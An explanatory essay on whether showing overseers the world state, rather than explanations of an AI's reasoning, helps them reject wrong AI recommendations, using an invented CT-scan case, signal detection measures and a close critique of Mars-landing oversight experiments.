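# Does showing people the situation help them judge when an AI's advice is wrong?

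## What can an overseer be shown, and what counts as catching an error?

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action to a person, the overseer, who must accept or reject it. Some decision aids are AI and others are much simpler automation. Doctors use them to read scans, courts use them to assess whether an offender is likely to be arrested again, and militaries have tried them for directing drones and ground robots. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied this arrangement for decades under names such as human-automation interaction and, more recently, human-machine teaming. Much of their work is about what the overseer's screen should show besides the recommendation.

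A 70-year-old man who has fallen has a CT scan of his brain in an emergency department. An AI tool marks a bright patch on the images and recommends treating him for acute bleeding, with a probability of 0.91. The doctor on duty, Adams, has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Adams and her patient are invented, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind as a worked example and lists its risks as missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary medical interventions. The paper distinguishes the clinician who uses the tool from the senior radiologist who audits it later. Adams's role is closest to what the paper calls real-time oversight, which means overriding single outputs before they do harm.

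Adams is there partly for accountability, since a court or a medical board can hold a doctor responsible but not an algorithm, and partly because the tool is sometimes wrong. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve that. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together outperform either alone. They say error detection depends on how detectable the error is, on the overseer's ability, and on whether the available interventions work. A change to the screen mostly affects how detectable the error is.

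Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

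Article 14 does not specify what the overseer should see. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act also fails to adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, because it puts the duty on providers. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A doctor who clicks "accept" on everything would fail that test even if her screen were well designed.

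### Four kinds of information

The simplest thing to show Adams is the world state, the facts on which the right decision depends. In her case, these are the unmarked images, the man's age, the blood thinner he takes, his blood pressure, a note that he moved in the scanner, and a scan from two years ago. A world-state display presents these facts without showing how the tool used them. Adams has to judge the recommendation herself, so the display can help her catch an error only if she knows how to interpret the facts. If the old scan has the same bright patch in the same place, the patch is probably calcium rather than fresh blood, and the recommendation is probably wrong. Experiments using a simulated Mars landing have tested this kind of display directly.

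A reasoning display shows how the tool weighed the facts and what it predicts will happen next. For Adams, it would show that the tool compared bleeding with calcium, gave a lot of weight to the patch's brightness and little to the patient's age, and predicts that the bleed will grow within hours if nobody acts. Researchers usually call this "automation transparency" or "agent transparency". A local explanation is narrower. It gives one stated reason for one recommendation, such as a highlighted patch with the caption "bright area beside the left ventricle". Adams would learn from it what triggered this alarm, but not which alternatives the tool compared or that it never used the old scan.

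An overseer can also be shown the tool's confidence, here 0.91. If the tool is well calibrated, about 91 of every 100 patients with that score are bleeding. But a single score doesn't show where the doubt comes from. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), a chapter of a report on human-AI teaming by the US scientific academies, describes a scheme by Mica Endsley and Debra Jones that separates uncertainty in the data (the patient moved, so the images are blurred), in their interpretation (blood or calcium?), in the projection (will it grow?) and in the decision (will treatment help?). Adams can't tell from the 0.91 whether the doubt comes from blurred images, which would be a reason to scan again, or is about whether treatment would help, which would not.

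Real screens mix these kinds of information. The highlighted patch is part of the scan, so it belongs to the world state, but it is also a local explanation. The National Academies chapter reports that both Endsley and Christopher Wickens, another human-factors researcher, want systems to display the raw data that went into an assessment, so that people can understand the system's limits or biases. A list headed "inputs used: current scan, age" does that. It repeats facts about the patient, but Adams can also see from it that the tool ignored the blood thinner and the old scan, which is information about the tool's reasoning. A display gives this second kind of information when it reveals what the aid did with the facts. The distinction matters more in an experiment than on a hospital ward. If one group sees extra facts together with how the system used them, and catches more errors, nobody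 can tell which of the two helped.

Which information helps an overseer also depends on how much time she has. The academies' committee uses "display transparency" for a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, and "explainability" for backward-looking information about the logic behind an action or recommendation. The committee believes that people under time pressure decide mostly on display transparency, and that explanations mainly improve their understanding for next time. With more time to read, both can influence the decision directly. Adams has some minutes, so she is somewhere between these two cases.

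"Transparency" has two nearly opposite senses. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, distinguish "seeing-through" from "seeing-into". In seeing-through, an operator who steers a distant robot through a fast, immersive link sees the robot's surroundings as if there were no machine in between. In seeing-into, the operator can inspect what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. The review covers only seeing-into. A world-state display is nearer to seeing-through, since it is meant to give a good view of the patient, not the tool. This is one reason findings about "transparency" do not automatically apply to it.

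### Situation awareness and mental models

Most of these displays rest on the theory that people make better decisions when they know what is going on. Endsley's standard 1988 definition of situation awareness, quoted in the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), has three levels: perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status in the near future. Adams reaches the first level when she notices the bright patch and reads that the man takes a blood thinner. She reaches the second when she connects the two and sees that a bleed in this patient would be slow to stop, and the third when she expects the pressure in his skull to rise over the next hours.

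A display can support one level of situation awareness without supporting the next. A page of correct, unsorted readings helps a doctor perceive the data, but a tired doctor may not work out what they mean. This is easy to forget when a designer reports that the operator "had the information". The academies' chapter cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in domains including military aviation, in which situation awareness predicted performance. That is good support for the general idea, but performance in such studies covers many things besides judging advice. People who understand a situation well may do well at a task without being any better at rejecting a machine's wrong recommendation, so that effect needs separate evidence.

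Adams can be aware of the patient's condition without being aware of the tool's (its current mode, what data it has, how it is performing), or the reverse. The committee considers people's awareness of the AI system critical for overseeing it.

Situation awareness concerns this patient, tonight. Adams also brings mental models from earlier nights, which are working ideas of how something behaves. The National Academies chapter treats mental models as general and fairly static, and situation models as needing constant updating. At least two of Adams's mental models matter here. Her model of the task covers what fresh blood looks like on a scan, how bleeds develop, and what falls do to old people. Her model of the AI might include that it rarely misses a large bleed but often takes calcium for blood. Either can expose an error. With a good model of the task, she sees that the patch is calcium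 and rejects the recommendation on the merits. She can also catch the error while unsure about the patch if her model of the AI is good, because she knows that the tool fails in this sort of case. Whether people learn such error boundaries, the lines between the conditions in which an AI is right and those in which it fails, is a separate empirical question.

A person's model of the AI can also become outdated. If the manufacturer retrains the tool, or the hospital buys a new scanner, Adams's rule about calcium may stop being true without warning. The academies' committee expects this problem to grow with systems that learn, and this is its main argument for giving people current information instead of relying on their training.

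Shared mental models extend the idea to teams. Two surgeons who have the same understanding of an operation, and of who does what, can coordinate with little talk. Research on human-AI teams also uses the term, along with "shared situation awareness". Endsley and Jones define the latter as the degree to which team members have the same awareness on the points that matter to both. The academies' chapter treats shared situation awareness as the more practical concept, because researchers have objective measures of situation awareness but find shared mental models quite hard to measure. The chapter also warns that mismatches are likely, because people and AI systems have different sensors and interpret their input differently.

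A mismatch between a person's picture of the situation and the tool's makes coordination harder, but it is less clearly a problem for detecting errors. If Adams's picture of the patient matches the tool's exactly, including its mistake about the calcium, she will agree with its advice and the patient will get the wrong treatment. She needs an accurate picture, which differs from the tool's wherever the tool is wrong.

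### The SAT model

The most widely used scheme for designing reasoning displays is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It applies Endsley's three levels to the machine, or "agent", meaning a system that pursues goals with some independence. At Level 1, the display shows the agent's goals, status, current actions and plans. Level 2 adds its reasoning, meaning the factors and constraints behind those actions. Level 3 adds projections of what will happen, along with their uncertainty.

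van de Merwe and colleagues describe an interface of this kind for a robot that follows a squad of soldiers. Level 1 gave the robot's current resource levels, Level 2 its priorities when following the squad, and Level 3 the consequences for its future resources, together with the uncertainties in all of these. For the CT tool the equivalents might be that it has processed every image and flagged one region (Level 1), that brightness outweighed location (Level 2), and that it expects growth within six hours, give or take a lot (Level 3).

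The levels sound like Endsley's, but all three concern the agent, so it is a mistake to read a Level 1 display as "the situation" and a Level 2 display as "the reasons". A Level 1 display may include some of the agent's readings of its surroundings, which give the overseer part of the world state as the agent has it, but no level covers the facts of the case independently of the agent. Eight of the 17 experiments in the review used SAT, and an earlier review that van de Merwe and colleagues discuss found that researchers differed over which information belongs on which level. "Adding Level 2" can therefore mean different things in different laboratories.

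### Why agreement, trust and accuracy mislead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital tests the tool on 100 scans. The tool is right on 75 and wrong on 25. Adams accepts 60 of the 75 right recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Two colleagues, Brandt and Costa, review the same scans. The answer is always either bleeding or no bleeding, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

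| Doctor | Right recommendations accepted (of 75) | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 25) | Agreements with the tool (of 100) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 60 | 15 | 70 | 75 |
| Brandt | 70 | 5 | 90 | 75 |
| Costa | 55 | 10 | 70 | 65 |

Agreement is the easiest thing to record, and many studies of reliance on AI report it. Adams and Costa each agree with the tool 70 times, but Adams catches 15 of its errors and Costa catches 10. The count of agreements combines accepted good advice with accepted bad advice, so we can't tell from a change in the total which of the two changed.

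Trust is an even less direct measure of whether people catch errors. Researchers usually assess it with a questionnaire, which records an attitude that can change without any change in what the person catches. In research reviewed by the National Academies, explanations raised people's trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful new information. A hospital that chose its display by asking doctors how much they trusted the tool might choose the one that made them least alert to its errors.

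Team accuracy seems safer, since correct decisions are what everybody wants in the end. But Adams and Brandt both finish with 75 correct decisions, and Adams catches three times as many errors. She pays for it by throwing away 15 good recommendations where Brandt throws away 5. Both of them, incidentally, do exactly as well as the tool would have done with nobody watching. For two-way decisions like these the sum is simple:

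team accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × CR

The pair's accuracy is pH + (1 − p)CR, where p is the aid's accuracy, H is the share of right recommendations the overseer accepts, and CR is the share of wrong ones the overseer rejects. For Adams, this is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, the same as the aid's accuracy alone. The pair beats the aid only when the overseer rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones.

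As aids improve, people become more likely to miss the aids' errors, and team accuracy becomes less sensitive to those misses. By the formula, a gain of ten points in catching errors adds 2.5 points to team accuracy at p = 0.75, but only half a point at p = 0.95, which a small experiment is unlikely to detect. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the increase in missed errors as the automation conundrum: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

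A procedure can improve overall accuracy while catching fewer of the AI's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using an AI, drawing on 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The tie-break procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the gains on its correct answers outweighed the losses on its wrong ones. The tie-break procedure therefore suits an organisation that cares only about overall accuracy, but not one that keeps people in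 the loop to stop the AI's mistakes, since it lets more of them through.

### Hits, correct rejections and signal detection

The correct-rejection rate directly measures how well an overseer catches errors. It is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects, and a low rate means overreliance. Adams rejected 15 of 25 wrong recommendations, a rate of 0.60. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the overseer accepts, and a low rate means underreliance. Adams accepted 60 of 75 right recommendations, a rate of 0.80.

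Neither rate alone shows whether an overseer can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because each also depends on how inclined the overseer is to agree. Costa could raise the correct-rejection rate to 1.00 by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, was designed to separate the ability to tell right from wrong from the inclination to agree. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

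The picture behind it is as follows. Each recommendation strikes Adams as more or less convincing. Right ones tend to be more convincing than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. She accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and her response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. In the simplest version, which assumes that both curves have the same width, two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

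d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer accepts. It equals one minus the correct-rejection rate. The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard normal (bell) curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.40) is about −0.25.

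For Adams, H is 0.80 and FA is 0.40. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09, and her c is −½ × (0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. A d′ of 0 would mean that she could not tell good advice from bad. The negative c means that she leans towards accepting advice. Brandt made the same number of correct decisions as Adams, but has a d′ of 0.66 and a c of −1.17. Brandt is worse at telling good advice from bad and accepts nearly all of it, which still leads to many correct decisions because the tool is usually right. Costa has a d′ of 0.37.

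Suppose a new display only makes Adams warier. Her d′ stays at 1.09 and her c moves to 0. Her correct-rejection rate rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, so she catches nearly 18 errors instead of 15. But her hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.71, so she discards about 22 good recommendations instead of 15, and the pair makes about 71 correct decisions instead of 75. Although she catches more errors, the display has not helped her tell wrong recommendations from right ones, which would have raised her d′. It might still be worth using if a needless operation is much worse than a missed bleed. Using the same kind of model, Berger and colleagues show that the best bias is about neutral when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and towards accepting when the AI is more accurate.

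Two sets of signal-detection figures may measure different things even if their formulas are identical. Berger and colleagues assume that people never change their minds when they already agree with the AI, so their rates cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with it. In those cases, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong, but adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. These rates suggest that people were stubborn rather than gullible. But the 80% excludes cases where wrong advice matched a person's own wrong first guess, and an overseer has the least chance of catching those errors.

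Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, define the signal in another way, as the presence of a theme in a word puzzle. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some participants had no help, some had an AI recommendation (with or without extras such as an explanation), and some had only tools for exploring the evidence. The AI was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the cut-off for declaring a theme present did. Compared with people who had no help, those who got a bare recommendation needed less evidence (c was lower by 0.19), as did those who also got an explanation (lower by 0.34). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation used roughly the same cut-off as the unaided group. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed these shifts. Because a "hit" in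 this study is a theme correctly found, the shifts describe how people judged the puzzle and only indirectly how they judged the AI.

The correct-rejection rate is also imprecise when the aid is good, because there are few errors to catch. With 20 recommendations per person and an aid that is right three times in four, each person sees five wrong ones, and a single lucky rejection moves that person's rate by 20 percentage points. If someone catches all five or none, the formulas give no finite result, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Analysts then have to move the rates slightly away from 0 and 1, or pool data across people, before using the formulas.

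## Does seeing the situation help people reject a wrong recommendation?

The most direct test of a world-state display uses simulated landings on Mars. Divya Srivastava, Mason Lilly and Karen Feigh, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked people with no relevant experience to approve or abort each landing after a computer advised them. Only some participants saw the weather and other conditions before judging a landing. The computer was always right in one phase of the experiment and wrong in four landings out of ten in the other.

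The four publications overlap. For the effect of the display alone, they rely on two samples of 90 people, and only one of those samples ever received a wrong recommendation. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) is a conference paper that reports the phase with the always-correct computer. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) is a preprint that gives the same test statistics for its phase 1, so the conference paper and phase 1 are one study. The preprint adds the fallible computer as phase 2. The journal version is *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024). Later that year, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) reused the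 data to compare the display with explanations.

### One landing, step by step

Each participant plays the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and has to land a probe. An "AI Mission Computer" plans the route down and advises whether to use it. The researchers simulated the AI by fixing all its answers in advance, so that every participant would get the same advice. There is no time limit.

In an invented trial, satellite coverage is good but a dust storm is blowing near the landing site. A participant in one of the world-state groups first sees three screens, which show the positions of the GPS satellites, the weather (from no risk to high risk) and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. In the slides for their conference talk, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) rate having two satellites as bad, three as okay and five as great. The participant then judges whether conditions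 are risky or safe enough for a landing, and the computer gives its own verdict. In this trial the right answer is "risky". The computer's verdict on the conditions was correct in every trial of both phases, even when its later recommendation was wrong.

Participants next see six charts of the proposed route: velocity against altitude, heating rate, heat load and acceleration over time, the track in latitude and longitude, and the landing confidence. Shading marks the safe, risky and dangerous zones, and training videos have taught participants to read the charts. The control group starts at this step, so its members never see the satellites, the storm or the entry angle. They may still get some indirect evidence of them, because the researchers matched the charts to the world state.

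The participant now makes a first decision to execute or abort the landing, then sees the computer's recommendation and makes a final decision. Comparing the two decisions shows whether the recommendation changed the participant's mind.

Srivastava and colleagues varied two features of this procedure. The world state was absent, shown, or shown with a short quiz, which had one multiple-choice question per screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Participants either only viewed the charts or also had to mark each one "good", "bad" or "maybe". This made six groups of 15 people, or 90 people per phase, and each person judged 10 landings. All were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for online studies.

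Before the landings that counted, everyone did six practice landings with feedback. The 2024 comparison with explanations gives the pass mark as five correct out of six. The slides give a different standard for phase 1, in which people had to get two of the last three practice landings right and correctly answer five of six questions about the world state during those three landings. The control group had no world state to answer questions about, so this standard can't have applied to it in full. If the world-state groups had an extra test to pass, the researchers may have screened out more weak participants from them than from the control group. The preprint doesn't report how many people failed, so the size of this problem is unknown. Because of the screening, the results also cover only people who had already shown they could do the task.

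### When the computer was always right

In phase 1, the control group's first decisions agreed with the computer in 60% to 85% of landings, compared with 80% to 95% for people who had seen the world state. The computer was always right in this phase, so agreement was the same as accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues tested the difference with an F-test, which compares how much groups differ from one another with how much people differ within a group. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (F(2, 82) = 10.4, p = 0.0001). By the usual conversion from F to effect size, the world state had a large effect, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in first-decision scores after allowing for the other factors.

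The difference between the groups had disappeared by the final decision. Every group then agreed with the computer about 90% of the time (F(2, 82) = 0.08, p = 0.93), because the control group caught up by following the advice. The display had made people better at judging landings, but it made no difference to how many they finally got right because the computer's advice was always correct.

Phase 1 contained no wrong recommendations, so nobody could over-rely on the computer. The control group, which did not see the world state, switched to the computer's answer significantly more often (F(2, 82) = 18.95, p < 0.0001). In the 2022 conference paper, Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance and conclude that the display protects against it, but the difference follows almost automatically from the other two results. A group that starts at about 70% agreement and finishes at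 90% has to switch in about two landings out of ten, whereas a group that starts at 88% has few answers left to switch. The preprint concedes that the tendency to agree may be a good thing in this phase.

Phase 1 therefore shows that people who have seen the conditions can judge a landing fairly well before they hear the recommendation. They need a judgment of their own to catch a wrong recommendation, but they may not trust that judgment when the computer contradicts it.

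### When the computer failed in certain weather

Phase 2 used another 90 people and a computer that was right in 60% of landings. Its recommendation failed under a specific weather condition, which the researchers did not reveal. They chose 60% because earlier research suggests that automation starts to affect people badly when its reliability drops below about 70%.

Before the recommendation appeared, the control group's decisions matched it in 60% to 75% of landings, and the world-state groups' in 55% to 70%. The difference was not significant (F(2, 82) = 1.58, p = 0.21). It would be easy to conclude that the display had stopped helping people judge, but agreement no longer measures accuracy. Suppose that a person's first decision is correct with probability a, whether the computer is right or wrong about that landing. The person matches the computer when both are right or both are wrong:

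agreement = 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

If the display raised a from 0.70 to 0.90, agreement would rise only from 54% to 58%, a change that an experiment of this size would probably miss.

By the same formula, a perfect judge would agree with this computer only 60% of the time, and a less accurate judge would agree less often if they were equally accurate whether the computer was right or wrong. Before hearing the recommendation, the control group mostly agreed with it more than 60% of the time, so their first decisions must have been worse on the landings that the computer got wrong than on the others. Those landings therefore also tended to mislead people who could not see the weather. Berger and colleagues' analysis left out cases of this kind.

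Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless treat 60% agreement as the ideal, on the grounds that a person who recognised the computer's limits would agree with it only when it was right. A perfect overseer would indeed end up at 60%, but so could a terrible one. Someone who accepts six of the ten recommendations may have accepted the wrong six:

| Right recommendations accepted (of 6) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 4) | Agreement | Correct final decisions (of 10) |
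|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 60% | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 60% | 2 |

The preprint's finding that agreement moved closer to 60% is very weak evidence that people had understood the computer's limits. Somebody who accepted six of the ten recommendations at random would also have 60% agreement, but would make 5.2 correct decisions on average. A group's average is even less informative, because a group in which half the members accept everything and the other half accept two recommendations also averages 60%.

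The final decisions are more informative, because Srivastava and colleagues separated the right recommendations from the wrong ones. Across all ten landings, the world state made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the recommendation in their final decision (F(2, 82) = 2.60, p = 0.08). It did make a significant difference when the recommendation was wrong (F(2, 82) = 8.1, p = 0.0006). As people's exposure to the world state increased, their agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40%, so the correct-rejection rate rose towards 60%. Agreement with right recommendations rose towards 100%, but the preprint reports no separate test for those.

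The result on wrong recommendations is a little suspect because it came after a test on all recommendations found no effect, and a researcher who keeps dividing the data will eventually find something. But separating out the wrong recommendations is the obvious division to make, it isolates the outcome that matters most for oversight, and a p-value of 0.0006 would survive a correction for ten or twenty tests. The sample size is a bigger worry, since each person saw only four wrong recommendations, which gives 360 decisions in all, 120 of them from the control group.

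### Did people become more discerning, or just warier?

A display that made people suspicious of every recommendation would also raise the correct-rejection rate. The preprint does not give d′ (sensitivity) or c (response bias), but they can be roughly estimated from the published averages. In Srivastava and Feigh's 2024 comparison, about 70% of final decisions were correct without the world state and about 80% with it, a statistically significant difference. If people who saw the world state rejected about 60% of wrong recommendations, the formula for team accuracy implies that they accepted about 93% of correct ones (their hit rate), since 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.60 is about 0.80.

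The control group's 70% accuracy isn't enough to work out both its hit rate and its correct-rejection rate. But if its hit rate was between 80% and 95%, its correct-rejection rate was between 55% and about 33%. Its d′ would then be about 1.0 to 1.2, compared with about 1.7 for the people who saw the world state. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded group averages.

Wariness alone is unlikely to explain these results. In the simple signal-detection model, an overseer with a d′ of 1.2 and an aid that is right 60% of the time can get at most about 74% of decisions right, even with the best possible cut-off. To reach 80%, the overseer has to become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. This suggests that the display, or something that came with it, helped people do so.

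People who had seen the conditions still accepted roughly four wrong recommendations in ten. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the display reduced the bias towards agreeing with the AI but did not eliminate it. It's also unclear whether the recommendations helped. In phase 1, people who had seen the conditions were right in 80% to 95% of their first decisions, before any recommendation appeared. In phase 2, with a fallible computer to consult, about 80% of final decisions were right. The two phases had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who could see the conditions might have done as well or better by ignoring the computer's recommendation.

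### What else came with the display

Besides seeing the world state, the world-state groups had to judge the risk explicitly and were then told the computer's own risk rating, which was always correct. A participant could have ignored the satellites and the storm and aborted whenever the computer rated the situation risky but recommended landing. Srivastava and colleagues describe the computer's errors as all "risky". If they mean that it recommended landing in dangerous conditions, this rule would have caught every error. Participants still accepted about 40% of the errors, so either many of them did not use the rule or the errors were not all of this kind.

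It is hard to credit the improvement to the facts alone, because the computer also interpreted them, and its interpretation was always correct. This is like giving the doctor with the CT scan the patient's records along with a note that is always right about whether the case is dangerous. The verdict could conceivably have reduced the display's benefit too, since people may be more likely to believe a computer's recommendation to land if it has judged the weather sensibly. Separating the two effects would require an experiment in which one group sees the conditions without the verdict and another hears only the verdict.

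Another difficulty is that the computer's failures depended on the weather, which only the world-state groups saw. The experiment therefore compares people who had the most useful clue with people who didn't. This is a fair test of whether the right fact can help, and the result shows that it can. But people who design displays for real systems rarely know in advance which facts will mark failures. If the computer had failed because of a software fault unrelated to the weather, the satellites or the entry angle, the three screens would not have shown that it was malfunctioning. They could have helped only by letting participants judge the landing for themselves.

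Srivastava and colleagues also state that they designed the errors so that novices could detect them. They couldn't have tested the displays with errors that nobody could detect. But some errors in real systems will be much harder to see, so the 60% correct-rejection rate can't serve as an estimate for those systems.

### Did people learn when the computer fails?

According to the abstract of *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, participants could "pinpoint the limitations and boundaries" of the AI's capabilities. The preprint also concludes that the display improved their ability to discern the AI's error boundary. This claim is stronger than saying that participants rejected more wrong recommendations, and the evidence for it is indirect.

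A participant who believes that dust storms are dangerous might abort every landing in a storm. Her decisions would look like those of someone who had discovered that the computer fails in storms, even though her mental model of the task is enough to explain them. If the computer's failures moved to some other condition while the weather stayed bad, someone who had only learned to distrust it in storms would miss the new errors, but someone who could judge a landing would still catch many of them.

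The procedure gave people little chance to learn the pattern anyway. They got feedback during practice but not during the ten landings that counted, so they could identify a failure only by comparing the recommendation with their own judgment. The preprint also reports no question that asked them directly when the computer tended to be wrong, though the final questionnaire could easily have included one.

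Srivastava and colleagues attribute the whole effect to shared situation awareness, but this explanation has a similar problem. They use agreement with the computer as a crude measure of shared awareness, and they had no way to measure the situation awareness of people who neither saw the world state nor marked the charts. They acknowledge this and infer the increase from performance instead. They argue that high-performing teams have shared mental models, so people who saw the world state and performed better must have had more shared awareness. But the better performance has other possible causes, including the computer's verdict on risk. The display may well have improved people's understanding of the situation, but the experiment shows only that their decisions improved.

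### Effort, quizzes and trust

Participants rated their workload afterwards on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. In phase 1, people who saw the world state reported more effort but less frustration, and thought they had done better. In phase 2, people who saw it again reported more mental demand (F = 6.5) and effort (F = 3.6), but the display made no significant difference to frustration (F = 0.7) or to how well people thought they had done (F = 0.5). According to the preprint's discussion, the display raised people's confidence in both phases, but the phase 2 test of how well they thought they had done does not support that.

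The display also takes time to read. Srivastava and Feigh found in 2024 that people took longer when they had more information, and that marking the six charts added most of the extra time. Their figure for the control group is about three seconds per landing, which is too short to read six charts and make two decisions. This is presumably an error, perhaps with seconds written instead of minutes, so the times are best used only to rank the groups.

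The quizzes were meant to make people process the displays properly. People who both saw the world state and answered questions about it agreed least with wrong recommendations. However, the reported tests treat the three versions of the world state as one factor, so they show that at least two versions differed, but not whether the quiz had any effect beyond that of seeing the world state.

Marking the charts had less effect. It made no significant difference to first decisions in phase 1 (p = 0.09) or to how often people accepted wrong recommendations in phase 2 (p = 0.12), and people who did it tended to report more mental demand and frustration. Srivastava and Feigh's later analysis, which added people who had received explanations, is inconsistent about whether marking the charts affected the accuracy of final decisions. Its table shows a significant effect (p = 0.014), but its text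 lists only the type of information as significant.

The conference slides go further and conclude that a quiz on either display improves performance but that quizzes on both weaken it. The conference paper tested whether the effect of one quiz depended on the presence of the other and found no sign that it did, either in first decisions (p = 0.52) or in final agreement (p = 0.97). People may still stop thinking about the landing if they are asked too many questions, but these data don't show how many is too many.

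People's use of the advice changed, but their stated trust in the computer hardly did. After the last landing, participants rated the computer's capabilities on a scale from −3 to 3. In phase 2, people who had seen more of the world state gave slightly lower ratings, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.48). This result does not support the claim in the preprint's abstract that the display "accurately calibrated" trust.

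### Would it work with other displays and other people?

The three screens showed the conditions at only one level of detail, so the benefit might have depended on that format. Srivastava, Jack Kolb and Feigh therefore ran a follow-up in which they made the same information more abstract for some participants and more detailed for others. According to Srivastava and Feigh's summary, task performance, shared situation awareness and trust were all robust to the change, and the information helped even when the detail was overwhelming. This is surprising, but the summary gives no figures, so either the format does not matter or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

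*The Effects of Inaccurate Decision-Support Systems on Structured Shared Decision-Making* (Kolb, Srivastava and Feigh, 2023) is about teams of people and robots rather than the Mars landing. Srivastava and Feigh cite it alongside the Mars experiments as evidence that information about the decision environment helps people who work with an AI, whether or not the AI is accurate.

All the participants in the Mars experiments were novices who worked with the computer for ten landings and could take as long as they liked. Professionals know more about their task, which should help them use a world-state display, but they often have far less time. In *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*, Amy Pritchett and Jennifer Ockerman study a close real-world counterpart. They examine whether information about the context of the procedure helps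 pilots evaluate a trajectory that automation has produced for an emergency descent. Under time pressure, this information improved the pilots' reasoning, but they were little better than chance at telling accurate plans from inaccurate ones.

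## Is it better to show the situation or to explain the recommendation?

Designers who want overseers to understand an AI's advice usually add a local explanation to each recommendation. Srivastava and Feigh argue for showing the conditions instead, partly for practical reasons. The AI already uses the conditions as input, so a designer can display the weather, for example, without knowing anything about the model that recommends a landing. Explaining a large neural network is much harder. Common methods approximate the network with a simpler model, so the explanation may not match what the network did, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. The company that owns the model may also want to keep its workings secret.

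They also argue that people should see the situation before the recommendation. In most accounts of decision-making, a person observes a situation, interprets it, and then decides. An AI that delivers a recommendation does the observing and interpreting itself, and an accompanying explanation makes the person work backwards from the answer to the facts. Someone who sees the conditions first can form a judgement and then compare the recommendation with it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe a weakness in their own experiments, which showed people the AI's answer and reasons before they had attempted the task. This made independent thought almost impossible and risked anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears.

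One objection to showing only the situation is that the overseer has to guess how the AI used the facts. Suppose Adams, the emergency doctor with the CT scan, looks at the old scan and decides that the bright patch is calcium, but the tool reports fresh blood. She should look again if the tool compared the two scans and found a difference she missed, but she should probably overrule it if it never used the old scan. Her screen shows the same facts in both cases. Srivastava and Feigh expect a well-functioning AI's recommendation to make sense to someone who shares its understanding of the conditions. But when a recommendation makes no sense, the overseer still has to work out whether the AI has failed or she has misread the conditions.

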